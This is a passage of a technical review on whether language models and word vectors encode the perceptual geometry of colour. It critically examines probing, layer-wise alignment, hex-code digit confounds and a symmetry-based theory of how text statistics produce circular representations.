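RoBERTa's 0.33 is the highest τ in the table, but it comes from the best of many layers, and the average across those layers is close to zero. The results with sentences are steadier. When Abdou and colleagues shuffled the CIELAB points among the words, no setup gave a significant correlation, so the modest agreement is probably real.

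The agreement between BERT and CIELAB also seems to be coarse. In both, the words nearest to "violet" include purple, lavender, pink and orange, and the furthest include aqua, olive, black and gray. Abdou and colleagues attribute the higher correlations to these broad clusters, and did not find consistent agreement about the order of colours within a cluster. *Color Me Correctly* (2025), a study of text-to-image generation, reports a similar pattern for the text embeddings of eleven basic colour terms, which cluster by hue but correlate only weakly with all the colour spaces it compares, including RGB and CIELAB. Abdou and colleagues did not test RGB, so their results can't show that the agreement is specifically perceptual.

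### What the linear mapping can show with 18 words

The 330 chips look like a reasonable sample for a probe, but all their vectors are mixtures of the same 18 word vectors. If p(w) is the share of people who gave a chip the name w, and v(w) is the vector for that word, the probe's prediction for the chip is

W × Σ p(w) v(w) + b = Σ p(w) [W v(w) + b]

The expression in square brackets gives each word a point in CIELAB. Eighteen vectors with 1,024 dimensions are nearly always independent enough for a probe to put these points anywhere, so without a penalty it would make the same predictions from 18 random vectors as from BERT's. It would only learn to predict a chip's colour from the names people gave it, which is fairly easy because people tend to give similar colours the same names.

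Cross-validation doesn't remove this problem, because when some blue chips are in the test set, others remain in the fitting set, and the probe has already learned where to put "blue". The shuffled control doesn't detect it either, because moving the coordinates to other chips breaks the connection between human names and colours. A more useful control would keep the chips and their names intact but shuffle the vectors among the words, so that "red" might get BERT's vector for "olive". If the score stayed near 0.75, the human naming data would explain it.

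The probe's score depends somewhat on the vectors, because the probe penalises large weights and some arrangements of vectors need larger weights than others. Still, the best scores in the table range only from 0.70, for co-occurrence vectors with a two-word window, to 0.78, for ELECTRA. BERT-mini, which has only 4 layers and 256 dimensions, reaches 0.73 at its best layer, against 0.76 for BERT-large. The average over layers varies more, from 0.58 to 0.75. In the distance comparison, the average τ is 0.04 for BERT-mini, 0.09 for BERT-base and 0.19 for BERT-large, which is better evidence than the probe scores that larger models align more closely.

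Abdou and colleagues also found that 30 to 40 of a vector's dimensions are enough to explain about 0.7 of the variance in the chips' coordinates, and concluded that much of the colour information lies in a small subspace. But mixtures of 18 vectors can vary in at most 17 directions, so 30 to 40 dimensions would usually capture all their variation.

### Warm colours align better than cool ones

In both tests, warm colours such as red, orange and yellow matched CIELAB better on average than cool ones such as blue and green. Abdou and colleagues relate this to a 2017 study by Edward Gibson and colleagues, who found that people communicate warm colours more efficiently than cool ones across languages. Gibson and colleagues argue that this is because objects people care about tend to be warm-coloured, while backgrounds tend to be cool. Abdou and colleagues suggest that this bias affects how people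 write about colour and, through that text, affects the models.

To test the connection, they calculated each chip's surprisal, a measure of how hard it is for a listener to identify the chip from its name:

S(c) = Σ P(w|c) log [1/P(c|w)]

P(w|c) is the chance that a speaker uses word w for chip c, and P(c|w) is the chance that a speaker who uses w means c. The linear mapping was less accurate for chips with higher surprisal. The correlations were significant but small, between 0.12 and 0.17.

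Both measures use the same naming data, though, so some correlation might appear whatever the model had learned. Suppose everyone calls 20 different chips green. A listener who hears "green" can't tell which one the speaker means. The 20 chips also have identical vectors, so the probe has to predict the same colour for all of them. Broad names could therefore produce both high surprisal and poor predictions even with random vectors. They may also explain part of the warm–cool gap in the linear mapping, where chips mostly named green or blue did worse than the rest. This explanation doesn't apply to the distance comparison, where each word counts once, but there the gap depends on a few words on each side.

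Abdou and colleagues then looked for features of text that predict how well each word aligns in the distance comparison. Words that occur more often directly before a noun, as in "red car", align better. So do words that modify a wider range of nouns and play more varied grammatical roles. Words that often occur in fixed phrases such as "Red Army" or "Black Death" align worse, which makes sense because these phrases don't describe a colour in the ordinary way.

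Abdou and colleagues do not explain the sign of their result for fixed phrases. They measure these phrases with an entropy that is low when a word appears with few others, and they report a negative coefficient. This would mean that words in fixed phrases align better, unless they reversed the scale before fitting. The analysis also estimates the effects of several related features from only 18 different words.

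These findings fit better with the idea that the models have learned how people use colour words than with the idea that they have learned how colours relate. The regression predicts alignment from grammar and word combinations, with no information about the colours themselves. Abdou and colleagues found no better alignment for words that often occur in statements such as "the banana is yellow", although we might expect it if the models were learning colour facts from those statements. In preliminary tests, two models trained on images or video as well as text gave similar results to the text-only models, but exposure to actual colours should help if the tests measure knowledge of colour.

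The two ideas are partly compatible. A model trained only on text has to learn about colour through usage, and descriptive uses may give it more to learn from than phrases like "Red Army" do. Deciding between the two ideas requires a task in which the model must apply the relations between colours to something new.

### Naming new colours from their codes

In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, Patel and Pavlick (2022) gave language models a prompt with 60 to 70 RGB codes, each followed by a colour name, and then a new code to name. The models received no further training, so they had to learn the connection between codes and names from the prompt. The colours came from a set of 367. The models were four versions of GPT-2, with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-3, with 175 billion.

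In one version, the examples were the six primary and secondary colours plus 64 chosen at random. A harder version used the same six plus 57 colours from a single region of the RGB cube, and tested the model on other regions. For instance, the examples might be mostly reds, and the model would then have to name navy blue.

Tables of colour names and codes are common on the web, so a model could have memorised the answers. Patel and Pavlick therefore rotated the whole set of colours by 90, 180 or 270 degrees. Each name then had a new code, but the distances between colours stayed the same. In a third condition they scrambled the names, which destroyed those relations. A model that relies on memorised codes should fail after rotation, while one that uses the relations between colours should fail only after scrambling. GPT-3's results match the second prediction:

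| Examples in the prompt | Answers counted | Original | Rotated | Scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random colours | top one | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Random colours | any of top three | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.12 |
| One region | top one | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| One region | any of top three | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.13 |

The paper's discussion gives GPT-3's accuracy as over 40 percent, which matches the result with random examples, not the harder test. The scoring is also generous, since "red" counts as correct for "deep tuscan red". A simple rule that needs no knowledge of how colour words relate could exploit this by finding the nearest code in the prompt and answering with the basic colour in its name. Rotation keeps the same colours close together, so the rule would work equally well on the original and rotated codes, but fail on scrambled ones.

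Patel and Pavlick's stricter scoring, which required the exact name, is more convincing because GPT-3 couldn't copy the right answer from the prompt, where the test colours did not appear. Its top answer was right 19 percent of the time in the original space, about as often after rotation, and 8 percent of the time after scrambling. GPT-3's answers were on average 96 RGB units from the right colour, against 175 for a random colour word.

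The smaller models mostly failed. With the generous scoring, GPT-2 got 6 to 11 percent right in the harder test. BERT-base, after training on 67 of the random examples, scored 8 percent in the original space and 10 percent in the scrambled one. Its distances had agreed slightly with CIELAB in the earlier study, but it could not use colour relations here. This may be partly because the task also requires a model to interpret numbers. Patel and Pavlick note that a rough sense of numerical closeness could be enough for the colours they tested.

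### How much static word vectors already contain

Static vectors, such as those from fastText and GloVe, show how much of the colour structure is available without context. Abdou and colleagues concluded that pretrained models encode the colour space "markedly better" than simple co-occurrence statistics. This is true of the distance comparison with their co-occurrence vectors, but fastText's τ of 0.23 is close to the 0.24 to 0.26 of BERT's best layer when the colour words appear in sentences, and higher than BERT's average over layers.

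In *The Shades of Meaning*, a 2024 student report for a Stanford course, Xu and Chung made the comparison with newer models. They fitted linear probes to 80 percent of a set of 2,054 named colours and predicted the RGB codes of the rest. GloVe reached an R² of 0.595, compared with 0.597 for Mistral-7B, 0.554 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, and 0.599 for Fugaku-LLM, a 13-billion-parameter model trained mainly on Japanese. Only the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, at 0.626, did noticeably better than GloVe. Probes fitted to shuffled colours scored below zero, so overfitting doesn't explain the results.

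This evidence is useful but limited, because Xu and Chung give no error bars and differences of 0.03 on about 410 test colours could easily be noise. They also used only the final layer. Loyola and colleagues (2026) found that alignment with CIELAB peaks earlier and falls towards the output, so the comparison may underestimate the larger models.

*Perceptual Structure in the Absence of Grounding for LLMs* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idobro, 2023) provides stronger evidence. It repeated the earlier tests on 953,522 colour descriptions from a website where users name colours, so the probe no longer depends on 18 word vectors. BERT-large scored about 0.40 on descriptions containing a colour word and 0.38 on the rest, well below the 0.75 of the original study. The names are also much harder because they include subjective phrases such as "mathematically perfect purple", and alignment was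 lower for more subjective names. FastText was again a strong baseline against BERT, RoBERTa and T5. Loyola and colleagues suggest that it handles unusual names better because it builds vectors from fragments of words.

The same study includes a task closer to Patel and Pavlick's. Given two colour descriptions, the models had to fill in a comparative, such as "darker" or "lighter", from 81 options. They did well even on highly subjective descriptions, often ranking the right word first. Loyola and colleagues infer that the models represent relations between colour descriptions but can't translate them into colour coordinates. But a model that favoured the most common comparatives might also do well.

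In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) compared static and contextual vectors more carefully, though on subjects other than colour, by rerunning published probing studies with static vectors. The static vectors predicted the coordinates of places with an R² of 0.50 to 0.59, while probes on Llama-2 did considerably better. Much of the transformer's advantage came from assigning places to the right country, and none of the vectors was good at ordering places within a country. A similar test for colour would check whether a transformer is better than fastText at arranging the different blues, or only at separating blues from greens.

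## Colour layer by layer in open-weight language models

Most of the scores so far come from a single layer, either the last or whichever scored best. Two 2026 studies measure colour at every layer of open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect. Loyola and colleagues give the models human-written colour descriptions, while Singh and Chopra give them hex codes, the six-digit codes that web pages use for RGB colours. Both studies find that the match with human colour perception declines towards the output. They differ on where the match peaks and how strong it is, probably in large part because they turn a prompt into a single vector in different ways.

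| | Loyola and colleagues | Singh and Chopra |
|---|---|---|
| Input | descriptions such as "dark green" | codes such as #9B081A in a fixed prompt |
| Models | Gemma-2 (2B and 9B), Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, PaliGemma2-3B | Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma-7B, Qwen-3-4B |
| Vector | average over all tokens | last token |
| Reference | CIELAB | people's similarity judgments |
| Score | CKA | RSA, and Procrustes after reduction to a map |

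Loyola and colleagues' main dataset has 8,521 plain colour descriptions in ten languages, 4,677 of them in English. A second has 21,364 names (such as "garden's darkest night") in six languages, from a website where users name colours. They also use 122 Munsell chips. Only one of their models, PaliGemma2, was trained on images as well as text.

### Alignment with CIELAB starts high and falls

The table gives the CKA scores of the five text-only models on English descriptions. Loyola and colleagues averaged the results over five samples of 122 descriptions each, to match the size of the Munsell set. The last two columns come from a separate test with up to 1,000 descriptions.

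| Model | Peak (122) | Last layer (122) | Peak layer (122) | Peak (up to 1,000) | Last layer (up to 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.26 | 0.09 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.25 | 0.17 | 4.4 on average | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.02 |

In the paper's table, the peak for Llama, Mistral and Qwen is at layer 0 in all five samples, before any layer has acted. This doesn't support the abstract's claim that the peak is in intermediate layers. At layer 0, the vector for "dark green" is the average of the embeddings of "dark" and "green", so in these three models the transformer layers don't make the arrangement of colours any more like CIELAB than it already is in the embeddings. This fits the earlier finding that static word vectors do nearly as well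 as transformers. Only Gemma-2-9B may have a later peak, but its position varied so much between samples (a standard deviation of 4.2 layers) that it is hard to interpret.

The decline is better supported, since it appears in every model and at both sample sizes. Loyola and colleagues attribute it to the training task. In a model that generates text from left to right, the last layer's activation at "green" is used to predict the next word, which usually depends more on grammar and topic than on the exact shade, so information about the shade can fade or become a small part of the vector.

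A similar decline occurs in models that process images. In *Beyond Color Geometry*, Igali and Shamoi (2026) compared the layers of eleven vision encoders with a model of colour naming taken from an earlier survey of 2,496 people. In encoders trained to match images with captions, agreement started high and fell steadily through the layers. It stayed high to the last layer in only two encoders, both trained to fill in hidden parts of images, a task that requires getting colours right. So the decline isn't specific to predicting words, and may happen whenever the training task doesn't require exact colour. Igali and Shamoi caution that the encoders also differ in training data and size, so the task may not be the cause.

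Loyola and colleagues also compare languages with each other by computing the CKA between the vectors for the same colours described in two languages. Depending on the model, it averages 0.56 to 0.71 at layer 0 and 0.29 to 0.56 at the last layer. The vectors from different languages are much more similar to each other than to CIELAB, and Loyola and colleagues conclude that models learn a partly universal geometry of colour language.

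Some of this agreement would appear even if every word had a random embedding. Suppose 40 of the colours are greens. Their English descriptions mostly contain "green" and their German ones "grün", so the 40 averaged vectors are similar to each other in both languages. Both sets of vectors then group these colours together, even though the model has learned nothing about green. Repeating the measurement with random word embeddings would show how much of the 0.56 to 0.71 comes from descriptions in the same language sharing words.

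### Basic colour words

Alignment is much higher for descriptions that contain one of the eleven basic English colour terms (white, black, red, green, yellow, blue, brown, purple, pink, orange and gray). Loyola and colleagues split the English descriptions into 2,916 that contain a basic term, such as "bright red", and 1,761 that don't, such as "dull teal" (for Gemma-2-2B they list only 27 of each). Peak CKA is 0.31 to 0.41 with a basic term and 0.07 to 0.10 without one.

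The paper takes this to mean that perceptual structure emerges mainly when language names a standard colour category. Shared words are again a simpler explanation, because "bright red" and "dark red" have similar averages and are also fairly close in CIELAB. A vector that recorded only which of the eleven words a description contained would therefore score fairly well. Comparing the shades of red only with each other would show whether the models represent more than the category.

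Descriptions without a basic term may reveal more about what the layers contribute, because they share fewer colour words. Their alignment peaks later, at layer 3 in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen, 6 in Gemma-2-9B and 27 in Mistral. The layers may be representing "shark skin" as a kind of grey, which the separate embeddings of "shark" and "skin" can't easily express. The effect is small, though, with every peak below 0.10.

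### Effective rank

Loyola and colleagues propose that alignment falls because late layers use fewer dimensions. They measure this with effective rank, which is based on the singular values of the table of vectors, that is, how far the vectors spread along each of their principal directions. If p(k) is the share of direction k in the total of the singular values, the entropy is

H = −Σ p(k) log p(k)

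and effective rank, in its usual form, is exp(H). Ten equally large directions give an effective rank of 10. If one direction holds nearly everything, the effective rank is close to 1. Across layers, effective rank correlates with their alignment measures at between 0.76 and 0.99 for nearly every combination of model and dataset. They conclude that late layers compress the vectors and lose fine distinctions between colours.

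This is weaker evidence than the correlations suggest, because effective rank and CKA both tend to fall with depth, and any two quantities that do so will correlate across layers. A perfect copy of CIELAB also has at most three dimensions, so a layer could have a low effective rank and perfect alignment. Late layers could instead have a few very large directions unrelated to colour, which would lower both measures while leaving the colour information intact for a probe. Removing the largest directions and measuring CKA again would help to show whether late layers lose colour information or only mask it.

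The small-sample bias of CKA, mentioned earlier, also depends on the number of dimensions. If we shuffle the colours in every possible way and average the scores, the result is

average CKA of shuffled colours = √(N(model) × N(colour)) / (n − 1)

where n is the number of colours and N is an effective number of dimensions, the squared sum of the variances along the principal directions divided by the sum of their squares. (For the bell-curve version of CKA that Loyola and colleagues use, the eigenvalues of the centred similarity table replace the variances.) With 122 colours and N(colour) = 3, a layer with 100 effective dimensions gets 0.14 by chance and one with 10 gets 0.05. With 4,677 colours the two figures are 0.004 and 0.001. On a small set, then, effective rank can raise the CKA score without any colour structure.

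The published numbers are consistent with this bias. In every model, the last-layer score is 0.05 to 0.07 higher with 122 descriptions than with up to 1,000. The correlation with effective rank is also higher on the 122 Munsell chips than on the main dataset for all six models, though the difference is tiny for Mistral. But the correlations on the main dataset are 0.78 to 0.99, and chance is negligible there, so the bias can't explain all of the correlation. Loyola and colleagues found scores near zero for shuffled and random inputs, but reporting a shuffled score for every layer and sample size would show how much of a last-layer score of 0.08 to 0.17 is above chance.

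### Does the geometry predict accuracy?

The paper also claims that alignment predicts how well a model can do colour tasks. The best result is for telling warm colours from cool ones, where linear probes reach 96.7 percent accuracy on Mistral's layer 6, 95.0 percent on Llama's layer 4 and 90.8 percent on Qwen's layer 2. Guessing would give 50 percent. The task leaves out purples and magentas (hues between 270 and 330 degrees), and a probe can solve much of the rest by learning which words are warm. High accuracy therefore need not involve any geometry, unless the test descriptions contain colour words that the probe was not trained on.

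In Mistral, Llama and Qwen, the probe peaks a few layers after alignment does. Loyola and colleagues write that the two peak at the same layer in Mistral, but their size-matched table and their test with up to 1,000 descriptions both put the alignment peak at layer 0. The results are compatible with a looser claim, that both scores are higher in the first part of the network than at the end. They also show that a probe can improve while CKA falls, which is possible because a probe ignores directions unrelated to colour.

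The correlation of 0.70 between alignment and accuracy in the abstract comes from one model, Llama, on one dataset, the website names. Its p-value of 0.035 is what nine data points would give, although Llama has 32 layers plus the embeddings. In the paper, 120 such correlations were calculated across four measures, five tasks and six pairs of model and dataset. Of these, 15 (12.5 percent) were significant, compared with about 6 expected by chance. The average absolute correlation was 0.38. If the others also used nine layers, unrelated quantities would average about 0.29.

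The relationship may still be real, since 15 is more than 6 and some correlations are very high (up to 0.96 for a measure based on distances). But the tests aren't independent, because neighbouring layers have similar vectors and the four measures all describe the same layers. The results don't justify choosing a layer by its CKA score when fitting a probe at each layer would answer the question directly.

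### A peak in the middle layers

Singh and Chopra find that colour geometry is weak in the early layers, becomes more organised in the middle ones and fades later. Qwen partly departs from this pattern, as its colour geometry strengthens again in the late layers. At each layer, they take the activation at the last token for each colour and compare the distances between these activations with distances from human judgments. They compare the distances both directly and after using multidimensional scaling to turn them into maps.

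The early weakness could come from using the last token. The example prompts that Singh and Chopra print end with the hex code, so the layer 0 activation is the embedding of the code's last piece, perhaps only "1A" in #9B081A. That embedding can hold the blue value, but attention has to bring in red and green from earlier tokens. We should therefore expect a rise across layers in almost any model that reads the whole code. Loyola and colleagues average over tokens, which includes every word from the start, so alignment can already be at its peak at layer 0.

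Loyola and colleagues also tested last-token vectors and found them unstable. Peak alignment dropped from 0.20 to 0.03 in Gemma-2-2B and from 0.22 to 0.04 in Mistral, but rose slightly to 0.24 in Llama and 0.23 in Qwen. They suggest that last-token vectors reflect position and prompt format. That can't be the full explanation, because Mistral and Qwen both peak at layer 0, where the vector depends only on the last token. The tokenizers may split the final words differently, or the software may have read the wrong position in some models. Until someone finds the cause, differences between models in last-token studies, including Qwen's rebound, could be due to the method.

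Singh and Chopra applied the same procedure to pitch, taste and emotion. The layer where agreement peaks, and the shape of the rise and fall, depend on both the domain and the model, so the results don't point to one "perceptual" layer. The domains are hard to compare, because the inputs and the human data differ:

| Domain | Example input | Human reference |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | #9B081A | similarity ratings |
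| Pitch | 261.63 Hz | similarity ratings |
| Taste | quinine-sugar | how often people confuse two flavours |
| Emotion | afraid | ratings of pleasantness, arousal and dominance |

Emotion is the most useful comparison for colour. An emotion word contains no digits and is usually short enough for the last token to hold most of it. A rise across layers therefore can't come from gathering the digits of a code, so it is better evidence that the layers themselves organise the domain. Taste is a less clear comparison, because "quinine-sugar" resembles "quinine" and "sugar" in spelling as well as in flavour.

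### Weak or well organised?

Loyola and colleagues call perceptual alignment weak, while Singh and Chopra describe a human-like geometry that emerges and then fades. These conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because their tests differed greatly in difficulty.

Singh and Chopra take their human colour data from Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, whose colour set consists of 14 pure spectral colours from violet to red. Getting 14 strong hues in the right order is enough for a good score. The descriptions in the other study also vary in lightness and strength, and include many pairs of similar shades that a model has to place correctly. (Which 14 codes Singh and Chopra used isn't quite clear. The spectral colours convert to codes such as #ff5700, with channels at their highest or lowest values,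 while the examples they print, such as #73B7C3, are more muted.)

Reducing the distances to a two-dimensional map also removes much of the variation that lowers CKA. If colour accounts for the two largest patterns of variation among the 14 vectors, the map keeps those patterns and discards the others, whereas CKA counts all the dimensions. Procrustes similarity is also high by chance with so few colours. Two unrelated sets of 14 random points in a plane have an average similarity of about 0.3 after the best rotation, and taking the best of about 30 layers raises it further.

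Singh and Chopra's confidence intervals may not correct for this. The researchers resample the colours with replacement 1,000 times and recompute the scores, so a typical sample contains some colours twice. The distance between a colour and its copy is 0 in both the model and the human data, which counts as perfect agreement. In samples of 14 colours, about one pair in 14 is a colour and its copy. Unless they remove these pairs, a model with no relation to human judgments would average a Spearman correlation of about 0.2, or about 0.27 for the ten flavours in the taste data. An interval that excludes zero is therefore not enough to show a relation to human judgments, and shuffling the colours would be a safer test.

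### Are the models comparing colours or digits?

A hex code is a numeral in base 16, with two digits for each of red, green and blue. Two codes can have similar vectors because the model encodes how alike the colours look or because the codes share digits. These explanations predict different similarities for some pairs. #7F7F7F and #808080 are almost identical greys but share no digits. #1F7F7F and #FF7F7F differ in only one digit, but the first is a dark teal and the second a salmon pink.

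For strong, pure hues, the explanations are much harder to separate. Along the hue circle, one channel is at its maximum, FF, and another is at 00. Neighbouring hues usually share both, hues a bit further apart share one, and hues on opposite sides share neither. Counting matching digits is therefore enough to arrange the codes in a rough ring. The prompt that Marjieh and colleagues gave to GPT models in 2023 includes three human ratings that illustrate the problem:

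| Codes | Matching digits | Human similarity (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| #ff5700 and #ff9b00 | 4 | 0.76 |
| #b3ff00 and #00ff61 | 2 | 0.45 |
| #FF0000 and #00b2ff | 0 | 0.02 |

GPT-4's similarity ratings for the 14 colours correlated at 0.89 with people's. Some of this correlation could come from matching digits in the hex codes, but other results in the same study required GPT-4 to connect the codes with colour words. It named 330 colours from their codes fairly well, and its Russian answers separated light blue from dark blue roughly as Russian speakers do.

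There is good evidence that language models mix the value of a number with its spelling. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) asked six models how similar pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 999 were. They predicted the answers from numerical distance (on a logarithmic scale) and edit distance, the number of digit changes, additions or deletions needed to turn one number into the other. On average, numerical distance alone explained 61 percent of the variance, edit distance alone explained 21 percent, and the two together explained 73 percent.

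Spelling mattered more when the notation was unfamiliar. When the numbers were in base 4, the share that edit distance explained in Llama-3.1-70B rose from 11 to 37 percent, while the share that numerical distance explained fell from 78 to 34 percent. The study didn't test base 16. Each number from 0 to 999 was a single token in these models, so the similarity in spelling didn't come from shared tokens. Hex codes usually take several tokens, and sharing some of them would be another source of similarity between codes.

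The same mixture of numerical distance and edit distance appears inside a model. Marjieh and colleagues fitted a linear probe to predict numerical distance from layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B. Its predictions correlated at 0.92 with numerical distance and 0.39 with edit distance. Some of the correlation with edit distance would appear anyway, because numbers that are close in value often share digits. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) reports a stronger bias towards spelling in models that turn a whole text into one vector for purposes such as search. In those models, the similarity between two numbers follows their spelling more closely than their values.

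Digits probably don't explain everything in Singh and Chopra's results, because their models can interpret the codes. The models' descriptions of #9B081A include "dark red" and "60% red, 3% green, 10% blue", and those percentages are almost exactly right. But this ability suggests a third explanation, that the models convert each code into amounts of red, green and blue. That would place the colours in the RGB cube, which also resembles human judgments, without requiring any information about how colours look.

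A partial correlation would help to separate these explanations. Write M for the distances in the model, H for the human ones and D for the number of digits in which two codes differ. The correlation between M and H after allowing for D is

[r(MH) − r(MD) r(HD)] / √{[1 − r(MD)²] [1 − r(HD)²]}

If a model correlates at 0.5 with people, and matching digits correlate at 0.7 with both, the partial correlation is only 0.02, so the digits could account for nearly all the agreement. Igali and Shamoi use this formula in their study of images, replacing D with CIELAB distance. One encoder's correlation with human colour naming fell from 0.44 to −0.03, while the best encoder's fell only from 0.67 to 0.47. A study of hex codes should allow for RGB distance as well as digits. *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* (2023)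 includes both RGB and CIELAB in its comparison of people with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but it examines the models' answers, not their activations.

The choice of colours matters too. For codes drawn at random from the whole RGB cube, the number of differing digits correlates at only about 0.15 with squared RGB distance, so the effects of digits and colours are easy to separate. A researcher could also replace every digit in such a set consistently by another, say each 3 by a C. This would preserve all the matches between codes but change the colours they stand for. If their vectors still matched human judgments of the original colours, the structure would have to come from the digits. Using colour names instead of codes would be a simpler check, though some names also share words.

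Nobody appears to have published such a control for the activations of a pretrained model. The closest test is Patel and Pavlick's, in which GPT-3 named colours from rotated codes. As *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues, GPT-3's success is evidence that it hadn't simply memorised the codes, but it could still have succeeded by comparing the numbers. Training a small model from scratch, with one arbitrary symbol per colour, avoids this problem because the symbols have no digits to compare.

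## Why text statistics can contain a colour circle

A model trained only on text can learn colour structure if the way people use words reflects that structure. For example, writers may mention orange in the same contexts as red more often than in the same contexts as blue. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, prove that if the association between words depends only on their distance round a cycle, word vectors trained on those associations form a circle or a closed loop. Their tests cover months, years and places, so the evidence for colour is less direct. Even if a model's hues form a circle, its colour distances could match human perception poorly.

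### From word counts to word vectors

The theory starts with a table that has one row and one column for each word. The entry for words i and j is

M(ij) = [P(ij) − P(i)P(j)] / {½[P(ij) + P(i)P(j)]}

where P(ij) is how often the two words occur near each other and P(i)P(j) is how often they would do so by chance. M is 0 for words that occur together as often as chance predicts, and 1 for words that do so three times as often. It is close to log[P(ij)/P(i)P(j)], a standard measure of association called pointwise mutual information (PMI).

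Methods such as word2vec learn one fixed vector for each word. Earlier work by some of the same researchers showed that this training approximately amounts to finding vectors whose dot products match the table. If the vectors have fewer dimensions than there are words, they can't match it exactly, so training keeps only the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, one per word, that is only rescaled when multiplied by the table, and the eigenvalue is the scaling factor. A word's coordinate along each eigenvector is its entry in that eigenvector (scaled to length 1) times the square root of the eigenvalue. The table's eigenvectors and eigenvalues therefore give the shape of the word vectors.

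### Six hues

Take the six hues spaced 60 degrees apart on the hue circle, and suppose association falls from 3 for a hue with itself to 2, 1 and 0 for hues one, two and three steps away. (M can't really exceed 2, but multiplying every entry by the same number only changes the size of the resulting shape.)

| | Red | Yellow | Green | Cyan | Blue | Magenta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
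| Yellow | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Green | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Cyan | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Blue | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Magenta | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Each row is the row above shifted one place to the right, which makes the eigenvectors easy to find. Give the hue at angle θ the number cos θ and multiply the table by this list. The result for that hue is

3 cos θ + 2[cos(θ + 60°) + cos(θ − 60°)] + 1[cos(θ + 120°) + cos(θ − 120°)] + 0 × cos(θ + 180°)

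Since cos(θ + δ) + cos(θ − δ) = 2 cos δ cos θ, this simplifies to (3 + 2 − 1) cos θ = 4 cos θ. The cosine wave is therefore an eigenvector with eigenvalue 4, and the same working gives 4 for the sine wave. The other eigenvectors are also waves:

| Wave round the hue circle | Eigenvalues | Effect on the word vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 9 | adds the same amount to every hue |
| One cycle (cosine and sine) | 4, 4 | puts the hues on a hexagon |
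| Two cycles | 0, 0 | none |
| Alternating plus and minus | 1 | raises every other hue and lowers the rest |

The constant direction has the largest eigenvalue, but it shifts all the hues equally, so it doesn't affect the distances between them. The two eigenvectors with eigenvalue 4 place red at (1.15, 0), yellow at (0.58, 1), green at (−0.58, 1) and the other hues at the remaining corners of a regular hexagon.

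The last direction puts alternate hues 0.41 above and below the plane of the hexagon. In three dimensions, the six points lie exactly at six corners of a cube, because each association (3, 2, 1 or 0) equals the number of RGB channels in which the two hues match. Red and yellow, for example, match in red and blue but differ in green. The two missing corners are black and white. If the associations had been 2, 1, −1 and −2, which follow a cosine, the last eigenvalue would be 0 and the hexagon would be flat. The same vectors can therefore look like a hue circle in two dimensions and an RGB cube in three, although the table contains no information about light or vision.

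Perfect cyclic symmetry also makes the spacing even, but in CIELAB blue is much closer in hue to magenta than to cyan. If text statistics contain that uneven spacing, it must come from departures from the symmetry. Finding the hues in the right order is therefore weak evidence of perceptual structure, and their spacing is more informative.

Karkada and colleagues prove the general result for any number of evenly spaced words and any association that depends only on distance. They find that in real text the association between months, or between years, falls roughly exponentially with distance, so slow waves have larger eigenvalues than fast ones. A plot of the two directions with the largest eigenvalues therefore shows a circle. For months, the third direction is a faster wave, which bends the circle into a saddle shape.

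The extra waves let a linear probe predict hue more accurately, because the probe can add them up to approximate a straight scale. From a perfect circle, it can predict hue in degrees with an R² of at most 0.61, as calculated earlier. If the vectors also contain the wave with two cycles, the limit rises to 0.76, and a third wave raises it to 0.83. In general, a linear probe may recover a coordinate well even though no single direction in the model is a scale for it.

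### Months, years and missing sentences

To test the theory, Karkada and colleagues counted how often words from a 25,000-word vocabulary appeared within 16 words of each other in 3.37 million Wikipedia articles. The association between two months depended mainly on the interval between them, and the word vectors formed the predicted loop. Activations in Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight language model, formed a similar loop.

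The exceptions have identifiable causes. "May" is out of place in the word vectors because it is also a verb. In Gemma, it moves towards its proper place over successive layers if the prompt makes clear that it is a month. The curve for historical years has kinks around the two world wars because many articles discuss a few particular years in those periods. Gemma's activations for 1735, 1835 and 1935 are also similar, because its tokenizer makes each digit a separate token. The same confusion of spelling with meaning affects studies of hex codes.

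Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, repeated the test for months on a much smaller Wikipedia sample of 17 million tokens. The interval between two months alone explained 87 percent of the variation in their association. The predicted and actual vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.96, compared with 0.35 when the months were shuffled. Storan and colleagues also extended the theory to symmetries other than a cycle. Using four astronomy books totalling 131,000 tokens, they placed celestial objects on a sphere with an average cosine similarity of 0.55 to their true positions, so even a small amount of specialised text can contain a rough map.

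In the experiment most useful for understanding colour, Karkada and colleagues removed the direct evidence of the months' order by setting the association between every pair of months to 0, as if months occurred together only by chance. They then computed 1,000-dimensional vectors from the altered table, and the months still formed a circle in the right order. Other words contain the same information, since "ski" occurs with December more often than with August, and "beach" does the reverse. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

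A simple model explains why. Suppose a text is about some time of year t, and each word has a favourite time t(i) around which it becomes more frequent. Averaging over all times of year gives

P(ij) = P(i)P(j) [1 + K(t(i) − t(j))]

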